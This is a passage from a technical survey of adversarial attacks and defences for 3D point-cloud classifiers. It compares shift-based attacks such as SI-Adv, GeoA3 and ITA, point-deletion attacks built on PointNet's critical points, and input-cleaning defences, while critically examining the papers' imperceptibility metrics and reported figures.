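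In *Can We Have It All?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple setting. In their experiments, training against larger pixel changes steadily reduced robustness to rotations and translations. They report that training on gradually harder changes of both kinds improved both kinds of robustness at once, so part of the conflict may come from the training method. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022), however, the best joint training still did worse than specialised networks in all settings but one.

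Most of this concerns invariance that a network learns. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), who derive guarantees for invariant classifiers in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, point out that two empirical studies of the trade-off left out networks that are invariant by design. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) did study built-in invariance in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, using shifts that wrap around the edge of an image. They show that a linear classifier with this invariance can use only the image's average brightness.

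In a simple example of their result, one class is a black image and the other is the same image with a single white pixel of value 1. An unrestricted linear classifier can put its boundary halfway between the two images, so an attacker needs a change of length 0.5. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to give all $n$ pixels the same weight, so the attacker needs a change of only $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or about 0.016 for 1,000 pixels. But the shift-invariant classifier also recognises the white pixel wherever it appears, which the unrestricted one may not. Built-in invariance can thus reduce robustness to small changes, though the example doesn't show how large the effect would be in RIConv++.

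### Invariance to changes that matter

A network can also be invariant to changes that should affect its output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image in two collections without changing the network's internal activations. An attacker can therefore change what the object is without changing the network's prediction.

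Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a definition. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people assign to $x$. For a correctly classified input $x$, an invariance adversarial example is an input $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*) = f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,$$

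where people must still see some valid class in $x^*$. They made such examples from handwritten digits, either with a program that moved each digit towards a similar one of another class or by hand in an image editor, and asked 40 people to label them. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

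They then tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any change of that size. On the program's examples, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the allowed change was so large that it included images of other digits. A distance measure that always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would avoid this problem, but finding one is as hard as the classification task itself, because the nearest labelled example would then always give the right answer.

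Built-in rotation invariance carries the same risk wherever pose alone separates two classes, even when no distance measure is involved. A plain flat board might be a door when it stands upright and a tabletop when it lies flat. As with the upside-down 6, an invariant network has to give both the same label however it is trained, so an attacker can cause an error by tipping the board over. Features made only of distances or inner products also have the same values for an object and its mirror image, so a network that relies on them alone cannot distinguish a left shoe from a right one.

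Invariance to the right changes can help, though. Tramèr and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained to resist large pixel changes agreed with people more often on the altered digits when the training also included small rotations and translations. They suggest that this discourages shortcuts, such as recognizing an 8 by its number of bright pixels. In their data, that number is a fairly good clue and persists under large pixel changes, but it does not define the digit. Even with the added rotations and translations, the classifiers agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

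For the board, a designer could restrict the invariance to rotations about the vertical axis, for example by always using the vertical as one axis of the frame. The network could then learn to separate doors from tabletops whichever way they face. But it would lose its guaranteed invariance to tilting, which a car needs to recognize a traffic cone that has fallen over.

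## Small shifts of points along or off the surface

Xiang and colleagues let each point move in any direction and penalised only the length of the move. Several later attacks also restrict the direction. A point can slide along the surface or move off it, and attackers disagree about which is less noticeable.

### Sliding and lifting on a sphere

Take 1,024 points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Each point has about $4\pi/1024 \approx 0.0123$ of the surface to itself, so neighbouring points are about 0.11 apart. If a point slides a distance $d = 0.05$ in the plane tangent to the sphere, Pythagoras' theorem puts it

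$$\sqrt{1+d^2}-1 \approx \frac{d^2}{2} = 0.00125$$

above the surface. If it moves 0.05 along the normal, the direction at right angles to the surface, it ends up 0.05 off the surface, forty times as far.

To first order in $d$, sliding the points along the surface changes only where they lie on it, much as resampling the object would. An attacker who slides points can therefore rely on two assumed invariances, to jitter and to resampling. Each shift is about as small as ordinary jitter, and the altered cloud is another sample of the same shape, a little denser in some places and sparser in others.

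The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances don't account for this. The table compares them with a point-to-plane distance, which averages the square of each shift's component along the normal.

| Change to the sphere | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Point-to-plane | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point slides 0.05 in its own direction | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 | uneven spacing |
| Every point moves 0.05 outwards | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | a slightly larger sphere |
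| Half move 0.05 outwards, half inwards | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | a rough surface |

The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are the same whether the points slide along the surface, the sphere is enlarged, or it is made rough. The point-to-plane distance is unaffected by the slide, but it has the same value for the enlarged sphere and the rough one.

The argument for sliding weakens as the surface bends more sharply. On a sphere or cylinder of radius $r$, sliding a point a distance $d$ across the bend takes it about $d^2/(2r)$ off the surface when $d$ is much smaller than $r$. On a round chair leg of radius 0.05, a slide of 0.05 around the leg is too large for this approximation and leaves the point 0.021 off the surface.

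### SI-Adv

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, built an attack on this idea, known as SI-Adv. It first estimates the normal $n_i$ at each point $p_i$ as the direction in which the point's nearest neighbours are least spread out. It then gives each point its own coordinates,

$$p_i' = R_i\big(p_i - (p_i\cdot n_i)\,n_i\big),$$

where $R_i$ is a rotation that turns the normal into the third axis. The third coordinate is then zero, and the first two give the position in the tangent plane. (The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, which would make the third coordinate $2\,p_i\cdot n_i$. The gradient is the same either way, because the offset stays fixed during a step.)

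Let $(g_{i1}, g_{i2}, g_{i3})$ be the gradient of the loss in these coordinates. SI-Adv drops $g_{i3}$. If the point slides in the direction at angle $\theta$ in the plane, the loss changes at the rate

$$g_{i1}\cos\theta + g_{i2}\sin\theta \;\le\; \sqrt{g_{i1}^2+g_{i2}^2} = s_i,$$

with equality when the slide follows $(g_{i1}, g_{i2})$. The number $s_i$ is the point's sensitivity, and the sensitivities of all the points form the sensitivity map. For a gradient of (3, 4, 12), the sensitivity is 5, although the full gradient has length 13. Here the attack gives up more than half of the available slope in order to stay in the plane.

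The white-box version takes 50 steps of size 0.007. Each step slides the points to reduce the correct class's lead over the runner-up, then re-estimates the tangent planes. No coordinate may change by more than 0.16 in total. The table gives results on ModelNet40. Each cell shows the success rate, the Chamfer distance in units of 0.0001 and the Hausdorff distance in units of 0.01.

| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | CurveNet |
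|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%, 7.00, 3.05 | 99.4%, 16.77, 2.40 | 100%, 15.32, 2.86 |
| Shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues | 99.9%, 3.25, 2.11 | 100%, 10.12, 2.46 | 100%, 7.48, 3.51 |
| SI-Adv | 99.8%, 2.15, 2.04 | 99.9%, 6.33, 1.27 | 100%, 6.25, 1.99 |

All three attacks were untargeted and had the same cap of 0.16, so this comparison is at an equal budget. SI-Adv succeeded about as often as the other two and changed the clouds less by both measures.

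The Hausdorff figures are probably squared distances, which would make the gaps larger than they look, though Huang and colleagues don't print their formula. If SI-Adv's largest gap on a DGCNN cloud were really 0.0127, the Chamfer distance of that cloud could not exceed $2\times 0.0127^2 \approx 0.0003$, which is half the reported average. If the figures are squares, the largest gaps are roughly 0.11 to 0.14. That is at least the usual spacing between points on the sphere, so the few points that move most probably move quite far.

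On ShapeNetPart, a collection of 16 object categories, SI-Adv succeeded on 90.9% to 95.2% of the clouds. The attack by Xiang's group succeeded on all of them, but its Chamfer distances were about 1.7 to 2 times as large. SI-Adv's smaller distances may come partly from failing on the harder objects.

The sensitivity map also allows a black-box attack. The attacker computes the map on their own network, then moves points one at a time, starting with the most sensitive. Each point slides a fixed distance forwards or backwards, and the attacker queries the target network and keeps the move if the target becomes less confident in the correct class. When the attacker's network was DGCNN, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of clouds against PointNet after an average of 30 queries, 99.9% against CurveNet after 82, and 95.8% against PointNet++ after 417. A comparable attack from image research, which tries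 single coordinates in random order, needed 115 queries for CurveNet and 684 for PointNet++.

The map carries over to other networks because networks tend to be sensitive in the same places. Across four networks, each pair shared on average 75.8% of their most sensitive 30% of points, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But the slides in these tests were 0.32 long, about three times the spacing on the sphere. A slide of that length takes a point 0.05 off the unit sphere, as far as the lifted points in the table above, so the term "shape-invariant" overstates how well it preserves the shape.

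Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well where the surface curves sharply. The estimated normals are less accurate at edges and corners, and a point can slide past an edge into empty space. They suggest taking more, smaller steps, which would follow a smooth curve more closely but would not by itself stop a point from sliding off the edge of a tabletop.

### Matching the curvature

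An earlier attack, GeoA3, lets points move in any direction and tries to preserve the local curvature instead. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) wanted to avoid stray points that make a surface look spiky. They argue that the patterns in a photograph hide faint noise, but a point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge it mostly by its outline and depth.

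The curvature measure, as Lou and colleagues later wrote it out, is

$$C(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N(p)} \left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\, n_p\right\rangle\right|,$$

where $N(p)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$. It is zero on a flat surface, where all the neighbours lie in the tangent plane. On the sphere above, a neighbour at distance 0.11 contributes 0.055. Enlarging the sphere leaves this value the same. On the rough sphere, a neighbour that moved the opposite way contributes between 0.6 and 0.7 (with the original normals), so a penalty on changes in curvature discourages exactly the kind of roughness that the other distances miss.

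GeoA3 adds this penalty to the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. It also continues optimizing after the network misclassifies the point cloud, to make the error more confident, which may be one reason why it doesn't produce the smallest changes. Wen and colleagues collected people's preferences through Amazon Mechanical Turk. These preferences can be used to rank attacks, but they don't show that any of the attacks goes unnoticed.

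Wen's group also points out that if an attack leaves the surface unchanged, sampling the surface again could remove the effect. They therefore made a second version of GeoA3 that projects each update onto the normal, so that the surface itself changes. The drawback applies especially to SI-Adv, because the closer its shifts along the surface come to pure resampling, the less of the attack remains after the surface is sampled again.

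### Moving points along the normal

Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, restrict movement in the opposite way from SI-Adv. Their attack, ITA, moves each point only along its normal, by less than a fixed width $B$, so the point's position along the surface stays fixed. They do this to avoid outliers and the uneven spacing that moving points freely or sliding them along the surface would cause.

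If neighbouring points move together, as on the enlarged sphere, moving along the normal is like zooming in or out slightly, as they argue. But the restriction doesn't require neighbouring points to move together. With $B = 0.02$, the width used in most experiments, one point may move out by almost 0.02 while its neighbour moves in by the same amount. With a spacing of 0.11, the line between them then tilts by up to about 20 degrees. The distance penalties in the attack's objective limit how often this happens, but neither measures roughness.

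Liu and Hu ran one of the few comparisons of attacks under the same limit on how far any point could move. Each attack had to make PointNet choose a particular wrong class.

| Attack | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 67% | 82% | 98% |
| Attack of Xiang and colleagues | 13% | 24% | 45% | 73% |
| GeoA3 | 79% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| ITA | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ITA has a large lead, even though the other attacks could have produced any cloud that it can. They could move each point anywhere in a ball of radius $B$, including along the normal, but their searches didn't find the clouds that ITA found. The table is evidence that searching along the normal is efficient, but it doesn't show that the normal is the most harmful direction. SI-Adv was also not in the comparison.

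In a second comparison, Liu and Hu dropped the common budget and measured the change each attack needed for 100% success. On PointNet, the attack by Xiang's group had by far the best Chamfer distance, 0.0003 against 0.0037 for ITA, but did worse than ITA on the four other measures, including point-to-plane distance (0.193 against 0.093). Liu and Hu explain that this version of the attack adds new points and leaves the existing ones in place. A few badly placed points then have little effect on an average over all the points.

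The absolute values in this comparison are hard to interpret. The printed Hausdorff formula squares the gaps, so a width of 0.02 should allow at most 0.0004, but the reported value for ITA is 0.0052. The reported values seem to come from a different formula, so they are safer to compare with each other than with values from other papers.

The attack was also meant to fool networks that the attacker hasn't seen. With shifts along the normal alone, clouds made using PointNet fooled four other networks only 4% to 15% of the time. Liu and Hu then trained a small network to distort the altered clouds so that the classifier recognised them again, and adjusted the attack so that its clouds still fooled the classifier after being distorted. This raised the rates to between 41% and 55%. The same training raised FGSM's rates by almost as much, 32 to 35 percentage points, so most of the gain does not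 come from the direction of the shifts.

Whether it is easier to see points slid along the surface or lifted off it probably depends on the sampling. On a densely sampled surface, sliding should be almost invisible, while lifted points form bumps. With 1,024 points, it is less clear which shift is easier to see. A random sample is already uneven, which helps to hide a slide, but on an evenly spaced cloud the same slide would create visible clumps and gaps. Showing people both kinds of shift, at the same length, on random and evenly spaced clouds would test this.

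### Bending the surface smoothly

SI-Adv, GeoA3 and ITA all let each point move separately. Lou and colleagues argue that penalties can never fully remove outliers from such attacks, because a few points still end up away from the surface whenever the network is hard to fool. Their attack, HiT-ADV, forces neighbouring points to move together and allows the shape to change.

HiT-ADV first picks a set of centres $c_i$ where the points matter to the classifier and the curvature varies strongly from one neighbour to the next. It gives each centre a displacement $\delta_i$, and every point moves by a weighted average of these displacements:

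$$p' = p + \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, e^{-\|c_i-p\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|c_i-p\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The weights change gradually across the surface, so the deformation is smooth, but the formula as printed doesn't confine it to areas near the centres. The weights sum to one at every point, so with only one centre the whole object would move by $\delta_1$ and keep its shape. The surface bends only where nearby centres have different displacements, and some of these places may be simple parts of the object.

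*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* takes the idea further. The attack starts with a sphere of triangles around the object, splits the triangles where the cloud is dense or strongly curved, and fits the resulting cage to the object. It writes each point as a weighted average of the cage's corners,

$$p_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \lambda_{ij}=1.$$

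The attacker then moves only the corners. The weights stay fixed, so each point follows the corners around it. This is meant to avoid the local dents that HiT-ADV can leave. The attack succeeded on every ModelNet40 cloud against all six networks tested, including PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and the more recent Mamba3D.

Unlike SI-Adv, the cage attack is designed to keep the altered object looking natural, even if its shape visibly changes. When ten people each picked the most plausible of five altered versions for each of 100 objects, they chose the cage attack's version 64.0% of the time and HiT-ADV's 20.7%. They compared the altered versions with one another, so the result doesn't show that anyone would mistake one for the original.

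The larger shape changes also transferred better. Clouds made on PointNet fooled the five other networks 20.5% to 68.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% to 17.1% for HiT-ADV.

### The choice of measure decides the ranking

Lou and colleagues used three measures to compare ten attacks. CSD measures how much the local variation in curvature has changed from the original, the uniformity score measures how unevenly the points are spread, and the KNN distance measures how far points lie from their nearest neighbours. Lower is better for all three. These are some of the results for DGCNN on ModelNet40, with the KNN distance in units of 0.001.

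| Attack | Success | CSD | Uniformity | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN attack | 96.15% | 3.232 | 0.399 | 0.608 |
| SI-Adv | 96.08% | 2.321 | 0.556 | 1.599 |
| GeoA3 | 99.71% | 1.029 | 0.289 | 0.865 |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 0.195 | 0.287 | 0.837 |

SI-Adv, which had the smallest distances in its own paper, has the worst uniformity and the worst KNN distance of all ten attacks here. This is as expected, since points that slide along a surface bunch up in some places and leave gaps in others. The KNN attack, which penalises the KNN distance, has the best score on that measure and the worst on CSD. HiT-ADV has the best CSD score, but its objective uses the same variation in curvature as CSD, so it has an advantage on that measure.

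"Imperceptible" therefore means something different under each measure. The point-to-plane distance doesn't penalize resampling or sliding points along the surface. Uniformity penalizes uneven sampling but doesn't use the original shape, so an untouched airplane would score well as an altered chair. The KNN distance doesn't use the original either, and it improves when points clump together. CSD compares the altered cloud with the original, but it barely changes when the whole object is enlarged.

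This comparison did not set a common limit on how far the attacks could move the points. Lou and colleagues tuned each attack until it succeeded more than 96% of the time and then measured the changes. The cage paper likewise let each attack reach its highest possible success rate. Neither comparison shows which attack would succeed most often under the same limit.

Scores from different papers may not be on the same scale. The cage attack and HiT-ADV papers report the same uniformity and KNN distance for GeoA3 to three decimal places, but its CSD is 1.711 in one and 0.439 in the other. On PointNet, the cage attack has a CSD of 0.429 and HiT-ADV has 0.471, each in its own paper. This gap of 0.04 isn't good evidence that either attack is better, because GeoA3's CSD differs by 1.27 between the same two papers.

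### Topo-ADV

In *Topo-ADV*, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) propose topology as another property an attacker might change. Their attack links points at increasing scales, records when separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities appear and disappear, and then tries to alter how long these features last. They suggest that classifiers rely on such features, so changing them causes errors.

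Like SI-Adv, the attack removes the normal part of every shift, but it keeps using the normals of the original cloud. It succeeded on 99.86% of ModelNet40 clouds against PointNet and 100% against DGCNN. The topological term seems to contribute little to the success rate. Against PointNet, the attack succeeded on 99.19% of clouds with only the misclassification term and 99.09% with the topological term added. The topological features did change, but Nampoothiry and colleagues don't report how much these features change under SI-Adv or random jitter, which would show whether changing them requires a special objective.

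Topo-ADV's reported imperceptibility is uneven. Its uniformity score on PointNet is 0.0121, about 24 times better than HiT-ADV's 0.2883, but its CSD on DGCNN is 2.855, the second worst of eleven attacks. The rows for the ten other attacks match those of Lou and colleagues to the last digit, so Nampoothiry and colleagues probably copied them. The gap in uniformity is more likely due to a difference in how the two groups compute the score than to a better attack. GeoA3, HiT-ADV and the cage attack all score between 0.287 and 0.292 on PointNet, which suggests that unaltered clouds score about the same. Running Topo-ADV's uniformity code on unaltered clouds would be a simple check.

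The paper also claims that the attack works with small shifts, but the smallest limit tested was 0.55 per point, more than a quarter of the unit ball's diameter. Raising the limit to 1.0 hardly changed the results, so most points probably move much less than the limit, though a few may still move a long way. On ModelNet40, the average Chamfer distance was 0.0024, but the Hausdorff distance was 0.23 and the L2 distance 0.54. In a cloud with exactly these values, at most five points could have moved 0.23 or more, because six such shifts would give an L2 distance of 0.56. The Chamfer distance is an average, so a few large shifts have little effect on it, but a viewer looking for outliers might see them at once.

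## Removing the few points a network relies on

Most of the attacks described so far move points. An attacker can also delete some points and leave the rest where they are. PointNet loses little accuracy when half its input points are missing at random, but it does far worse when an attacker chooses which points to delete.

### The critical-point theorem

PointNet's core computes $K$ numbers for each point and takes the maximum of each number over all points. Qi and colleagues prove that every cloud $S$ has a critical subset $C_S$ of at most $K$ points and a largest set $N_S$, such that any cloud that contains $C_S$ and is contained in $N_S$ gives the same output as $S$.

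The proof follows from the maximum. Let $u_j(S) = \max_{x\in S} h_j(x)$ be the $j$-th pooled number. For each $j$, choose a point $c_j$ in $S$ that attains this maximum, and let $C_S$ contain the chosen points. There are at most $K$ of them, because one point may supply several maxima. Let $N_S$ contain every point $p$ in space with $h_j(p)\le u_j(S)$ for all $j$. If a cloud $T$ contains $C_S$ and lies inside $N_S$, then

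$$u_j(S) = h_j(c_j) \;\le\; \max_{x\in T} h_j(x) \;\le\; u_j(S).$$

All $K$ pooled numbers are therefore the same for $T$ as for $S$, and the last part of the network receives nothing else.

The bound on the number of critical points is weak in practice. The published network has $K = 1{,}024$, so for a cloud of 1,024 points the theorem allows every point to be critical. The two alignment networks in the full PointNet each take another 1,024 maxima over the points, which raises the bound to 3,072. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, counted the critical points of 1,000 test objects and typically found 450 to 500 among 2,048 points, roughly a quarter.

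### A network that measures length

For example, a network that takes points on a line and uses $h(x) = (x, -x)$ records only the largest and smallest coordinates. It might classify an object as long if these are more than 0.5 apart. For the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the length is 0.8, the critical points are 0.1 and 0.9, and $N_S$ is the interval between them. Deleting 0.3 and 0.4, or adding a thousand points inside the interval, doesn't change the output. If an attacker deletes only 0.9, the length falls to 0.3 and the network classifies the object as short.

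If half of 1,000 points evenly spaced from 0 to 1 are deleted at random, both end points survive only about a quarter of the time, so the theorem usually doesn't apply. But the outermost surviving points are usually close to the original ends, so the length falls on average only from 1 to about 0.998. An attacker who instead deletes the 500 points at one end halves the length.

PointNet's tolerance of random deletion must also depend on surviving points that can substitute for deleted critical ones. If a quarter of the points are critical, deleting 20 of 2,048 at random removes at least one critical point more than 99% of the time. Qi and colleagues therefore combine the theorem with the continuity of $h$. If $h_j$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points, and every critical point has a surviving neighbour within a distance $\delta$, no pooled number falls by more than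 $L\delta$. Random deletion usually leaves such neighbours, but an attacker can delete them along with the critical points.

### Scoring a point by moving it to the centre

To find the most damaging deletions, an attacker wants to know how much the loss rises when each point is removed. Deletion has no gradient, because a point is either present or absent. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) therefore approximate it by moving the point to the centre of the cloud, a movement that has a gradient. They argue that a point at the centre contributes almost nothing to the object's shape, so moving it there should have much the same effect as deleting it. They tested this on thousands of clouds by deleting or moving 100 of 1,024 points, and PointNet gave the same prediction for both versions in more than 95% of cases.

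The centre $x_c$ is the median of each coordinate, which a few stray points hardly affect. If $r_i$ is the distance of point $x_i$ from the centre and $J$ the loss, the score is

$$s_i = -\,r_i^{2}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial r_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial r_i} = \nabla_{x_i} J\cdot\frac{x_i - x_c}{r_i}.$$

Moving a point a small step inwards raises the loss by $-\partial J/\partial r_i$ per unit of distance. Extrapolating this rate to the centre gives an estimated total rise of $-r_i\,\partial J/\partial r_i$. The score multiplies this estimate by $r_i$ again to give outer points more weight. For example, a point 0.8 from the centre with a slope of −0.5 scores 0.32, whereas a point 0.2 from the centre with a slope of −1 scores 0.04.

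In PointNet, a point that supplies no maximum has a gradient of zero and therefore a score of zero. The scores thus rank the critical points by their effect on the correct class, which the theorem does not do. They can still overestimate a point's importance, because a neighbour may take over its maximum as soon as it moves. The attack therefore deletes only five points at a time and then recomputes all the scores. (The printed algorithm deletes the lowest scores where the text calls for the highest, apparently by mistake.)

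The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points. The first two columns of figures come from Zheng and colleagues. The last two come from later results in *IF-Defense* (2020), some of which Zhang and colleagues reprint.

| Network | Up to 200 random deletions | 200 chosen | 100 chosen, later test | 200 chosen, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87% to 89% | 44.3% | 64.67% | 40.24% |
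| PointNet++ | 88% to 90% | 58.5% | 80.19% | 68.96% |
| DGCNN | 89% to 91% | 64.2% | 75.16% | 55.06% |
| PointConv | not tested | not tested | 77.96% | 64.02% |

PointNet is the most fragile in both sets of tests, but DGCNN and PointNet++ rank in the opposite order in the second set. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that DGCNN withstands deletion best because it captures more local and global information, though the later figures don't support this.

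Deleting points by score also lowers accuracy more than using the critical subset alone. When Zheng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the points that supplied the most maxima, PointNet's accuracy was still 58.1% after 200 deletions. Deleting 600 points by score brought its accuracy close to zero, while deleting 600 at random left it above 80%.

Deleting the points with the lowest scores raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. Zheng and colleagues compare this to removing noise, but it would not work as a defence in this form because the scores are computed from the loss, which requires the correct label.

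### Occlusion by deletion

Wicker and Kwiatkowska define an occlusion as any subset of the original cloud and look for the smallest deletion that changes the network's answer. A cloud of $n$ points has about $2^n$ subsets, so their attack searches only among critical points. It goes through them and deletes each one unless that would make the network more confident in the correct class. It then recomputes the critical set, because other points now supply the maxima that the deleted points did. Once the network misclassifies the cloud, the attack restores every point it can without undoing the error.

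An exhaustive search over all orders would provably find the smallest deletion. In the experiments, the search stopped after two or five seconds per object, so even smaller deletions may exist.

The next table shows accuracy on 200 test objects from each collection, first after random deletion and then after chosen deletion. KITTI contains laser scans recorded from a car, and the task there was to distinguish cars, trucks and other objects.

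| Share of input deleted | PointNet, ModelNet40 | VoxNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 79.4%, 17.9% | 60.9%, 0% | 72.5%, 49.5% |
| 50% | 78.2%, 4.1% | 39.1%, 0% | 72.0%, 37.5% |
| 75% | 74.3%, 0% | 12.3%, 0% | 68.5%, 0% |
| 95% | 35.9%, 0% | 2.0%, 0% | 40.5%, 0% |

When a quarter of the points are removed, choosing which ones to remove lowers PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 by a further 61.5 percentage points. VoxNet, which takes occupied cubes as input instead of points, did even worse, misclassifying every object after 6.5% of its occupied cubes were deleted. This weakness is therefore not limited to networks that max-pool over points. PointNet was more robust on KITTI, though that task has only three classes and so fewer possible wrong answers.

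The attack also works without access to the network's internals. An attacker can find the critical points by deleting one point at a time and checking whether the scores change. On KITTI this took 24.28 seconds per object, compared with 5.06 with access to the internals, and lowered PointNet's accuracy by the same amounts. The accompanying proof assumes only that the last part of the network has no zero weights. This assumption is not quite enough, because units that output zero for every negative input can hide a change. The experiment suggests that such cases are rare.

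The term "occlusion" fits these deletions only loosely, because a real obstacle hides everything behind it, while the attack can remove single points and leave their neighbours.

Random tests miss the problem because they try so few of the possible deletions. There are about $10^{218}$ ways to delete 200 of 1,024 points. If one in a billion of these deletions caused an error, a random test would almost never find one, yet an attacker would have about $10^{209}$ to choose from. A network can therefore be nearly invariant to density changes on average and still fail on a particular one.

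### Newer networks

Few recent studies test deleting points. *APC* describes shifting points as the most widely explored kind of attack. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace* (2026) includes PointMamba, a state-space model (a newer type of network), but compares attacks by how far they may move the points.

*3D-ANC* (2025) tested the attack by Zheng and colleagues on Point Cloud Transformer, an attention-based network from 2021. With clouds of 2,048 points, the transformer kept an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 69.6% for DGCNN and 65.0% for PointNet. This is the best result so far for an undefended network, but an iterative gradient attack that shifts points reduced the same transformer's accuracy to 7.4%.

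The paper also proposes a different final layer and training loss, which raised PointNet's accuracy under deletion from 65.0% to 80.4%. If the gain is real, about 44% of PointNet's errors under deletion were avoidable, and in those cases the deleted points were not essential to the class. But the same change raised accuracy under the iterative gradient attack from 1.6% to 80.2%, with a loss that does not use attacked clouds. Such a large gain could come partly from gradients becoming less useful to the attacker. The deletion attack also relies on gradients, so its smaller gain could have the same cause. Testing the modified network on clouds attacked using the original PointNet would help separate the two explanations.

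### When a deletion changes the object

Removing half of a rod leaves a shorter rod, so the network in the earlier example may be right to change its answer. The accuracy figures above count every changed answer as an error, so some of those errors may also be correct answers.

Deleting points changes only the density of a cloud if the remaining points still sample the same surface, so that every deleted point has a remaining neighbour at about the usual spacing. Random deletion of 200 points from 1,024 nearly always meets this condition. The probability of losing a given point and its five nearest neighbours is about 0.00006, so at most about 6% of clouds would have such a gap. If an attacker instead deletes 200 adjacent points from a sphere of radius 1, the middle of the hole is 0.88 from the nearest remaining point.

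The saliency attack falls between these extremes. Zheng and colleagues report that the deleted points always form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. For 200 deletions on DGCNN, *IF-Defense* gives an average Chamfer distance of 0.00436. If this figure comes from the averaged formula with squared gaps, a deleted point is typically about 0.15 from its nearest survivor. Random deletion from a randomly sampled sphere would give about 0.07. The attack therefore seems to open real holes that resampling alone would not explain.

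Deleting points can leave a hole in an object without changing its class. *IF-Defense* shows an airplane missing its head, which most people would presumably still call an airplane. But Zheng and colleagues say that people see some of their attacked clouds as other objects, including a bench that lost only 5% of its points. They take this as a sign that the scores identify the parts that matter to people. It also means that those clouds are not adversarial examples, because their true class has changed. *Less Is More* (2025) also says the attack compromises the shape's integrity, although it groups deletion with the sparse attacks that researchers use for stealth.

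Some of the damage does not seem to depend on which network is attacked. Removing 200 points chosen to fool PointNet lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 91.49% to 73.14% and PointConv's from 88.49% to 76.26%. Both drops are half of what attacking each network directly causes. Either the deletions remove parts that any classifier would need, or the networks share a weakness.

The clearest errors come from very small deletions. In Wicker and Kwiatkowska's examples, PointNet labels a man as a plant after 32 of 2,048 points are removed, and a car as a sofa after 26 changes. Losing under 2% of the points seems unlikely to turn a man into a plant. These examples were chosen as illustrations, though, and PointNet still classified 64.67% of the clouds correctly after they lost about a tenth of their points.

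The number of deleted points does not show whether a deletion is harmless, because 50 scattered points and the 50 points of a lamp's base give the same count. A guarantee that covers every deletion up to a given number, like that of Liu and colleagues, has to treat the two alike. People tolerate random thinning well, but nobody appears to have asked them to name clouds after a saliency attack. An experiment could measure how often the attack changes the class people see by showing one group the attacked clouds and another group randomly thinned clouds with the same number of points. Only a drop in the network's accuracy beyond the drop in people's would then count as the network's failure.

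## Cleaning the cloud before classification, and adversarial training

If an object keeps its class when its points become sparser or shift slightly, a defender can resample or smooth every incoming cloud. This is meant to leave an ordinary chair recognisable but destroy an attacker's carefully chosen changes. Cleaning can stop adversarial examples that already exist because it changes the cloud the classifier receives, whereas IT-Defense leaves the classifier's answers as they were.

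### Four ways to clean a cloud

Simple random sampling keeps a random subset of the points. Ji, Wang and colleagues dropped 500 of 1,024 points this way in their 2023 benchmark, *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. Altered points are as likely to be kept as any others, so the method helps only if the attack fails with about half of them removed.

Statistical outlier removal looks for points that are far from their neighbours. It computes each point's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours,

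$$d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j\in N_k(x_i)}\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

and keeps the point only if $d_i < \mu+\alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. The usual settings are $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the filter would discard about 14% of the points in an unaltered cloud.

The threshold depends on the cloud, so an attacker can raise it. Suppose nine of ten points have $d_i=0.10$ and one has $d_i=0.30$. The threshold is then 0.186, and the filter removes the point with $d_i=0.30$. If five of the ten points have $d_i=0.30$, the threshold rises to 0.31 and the filter removes nothing.

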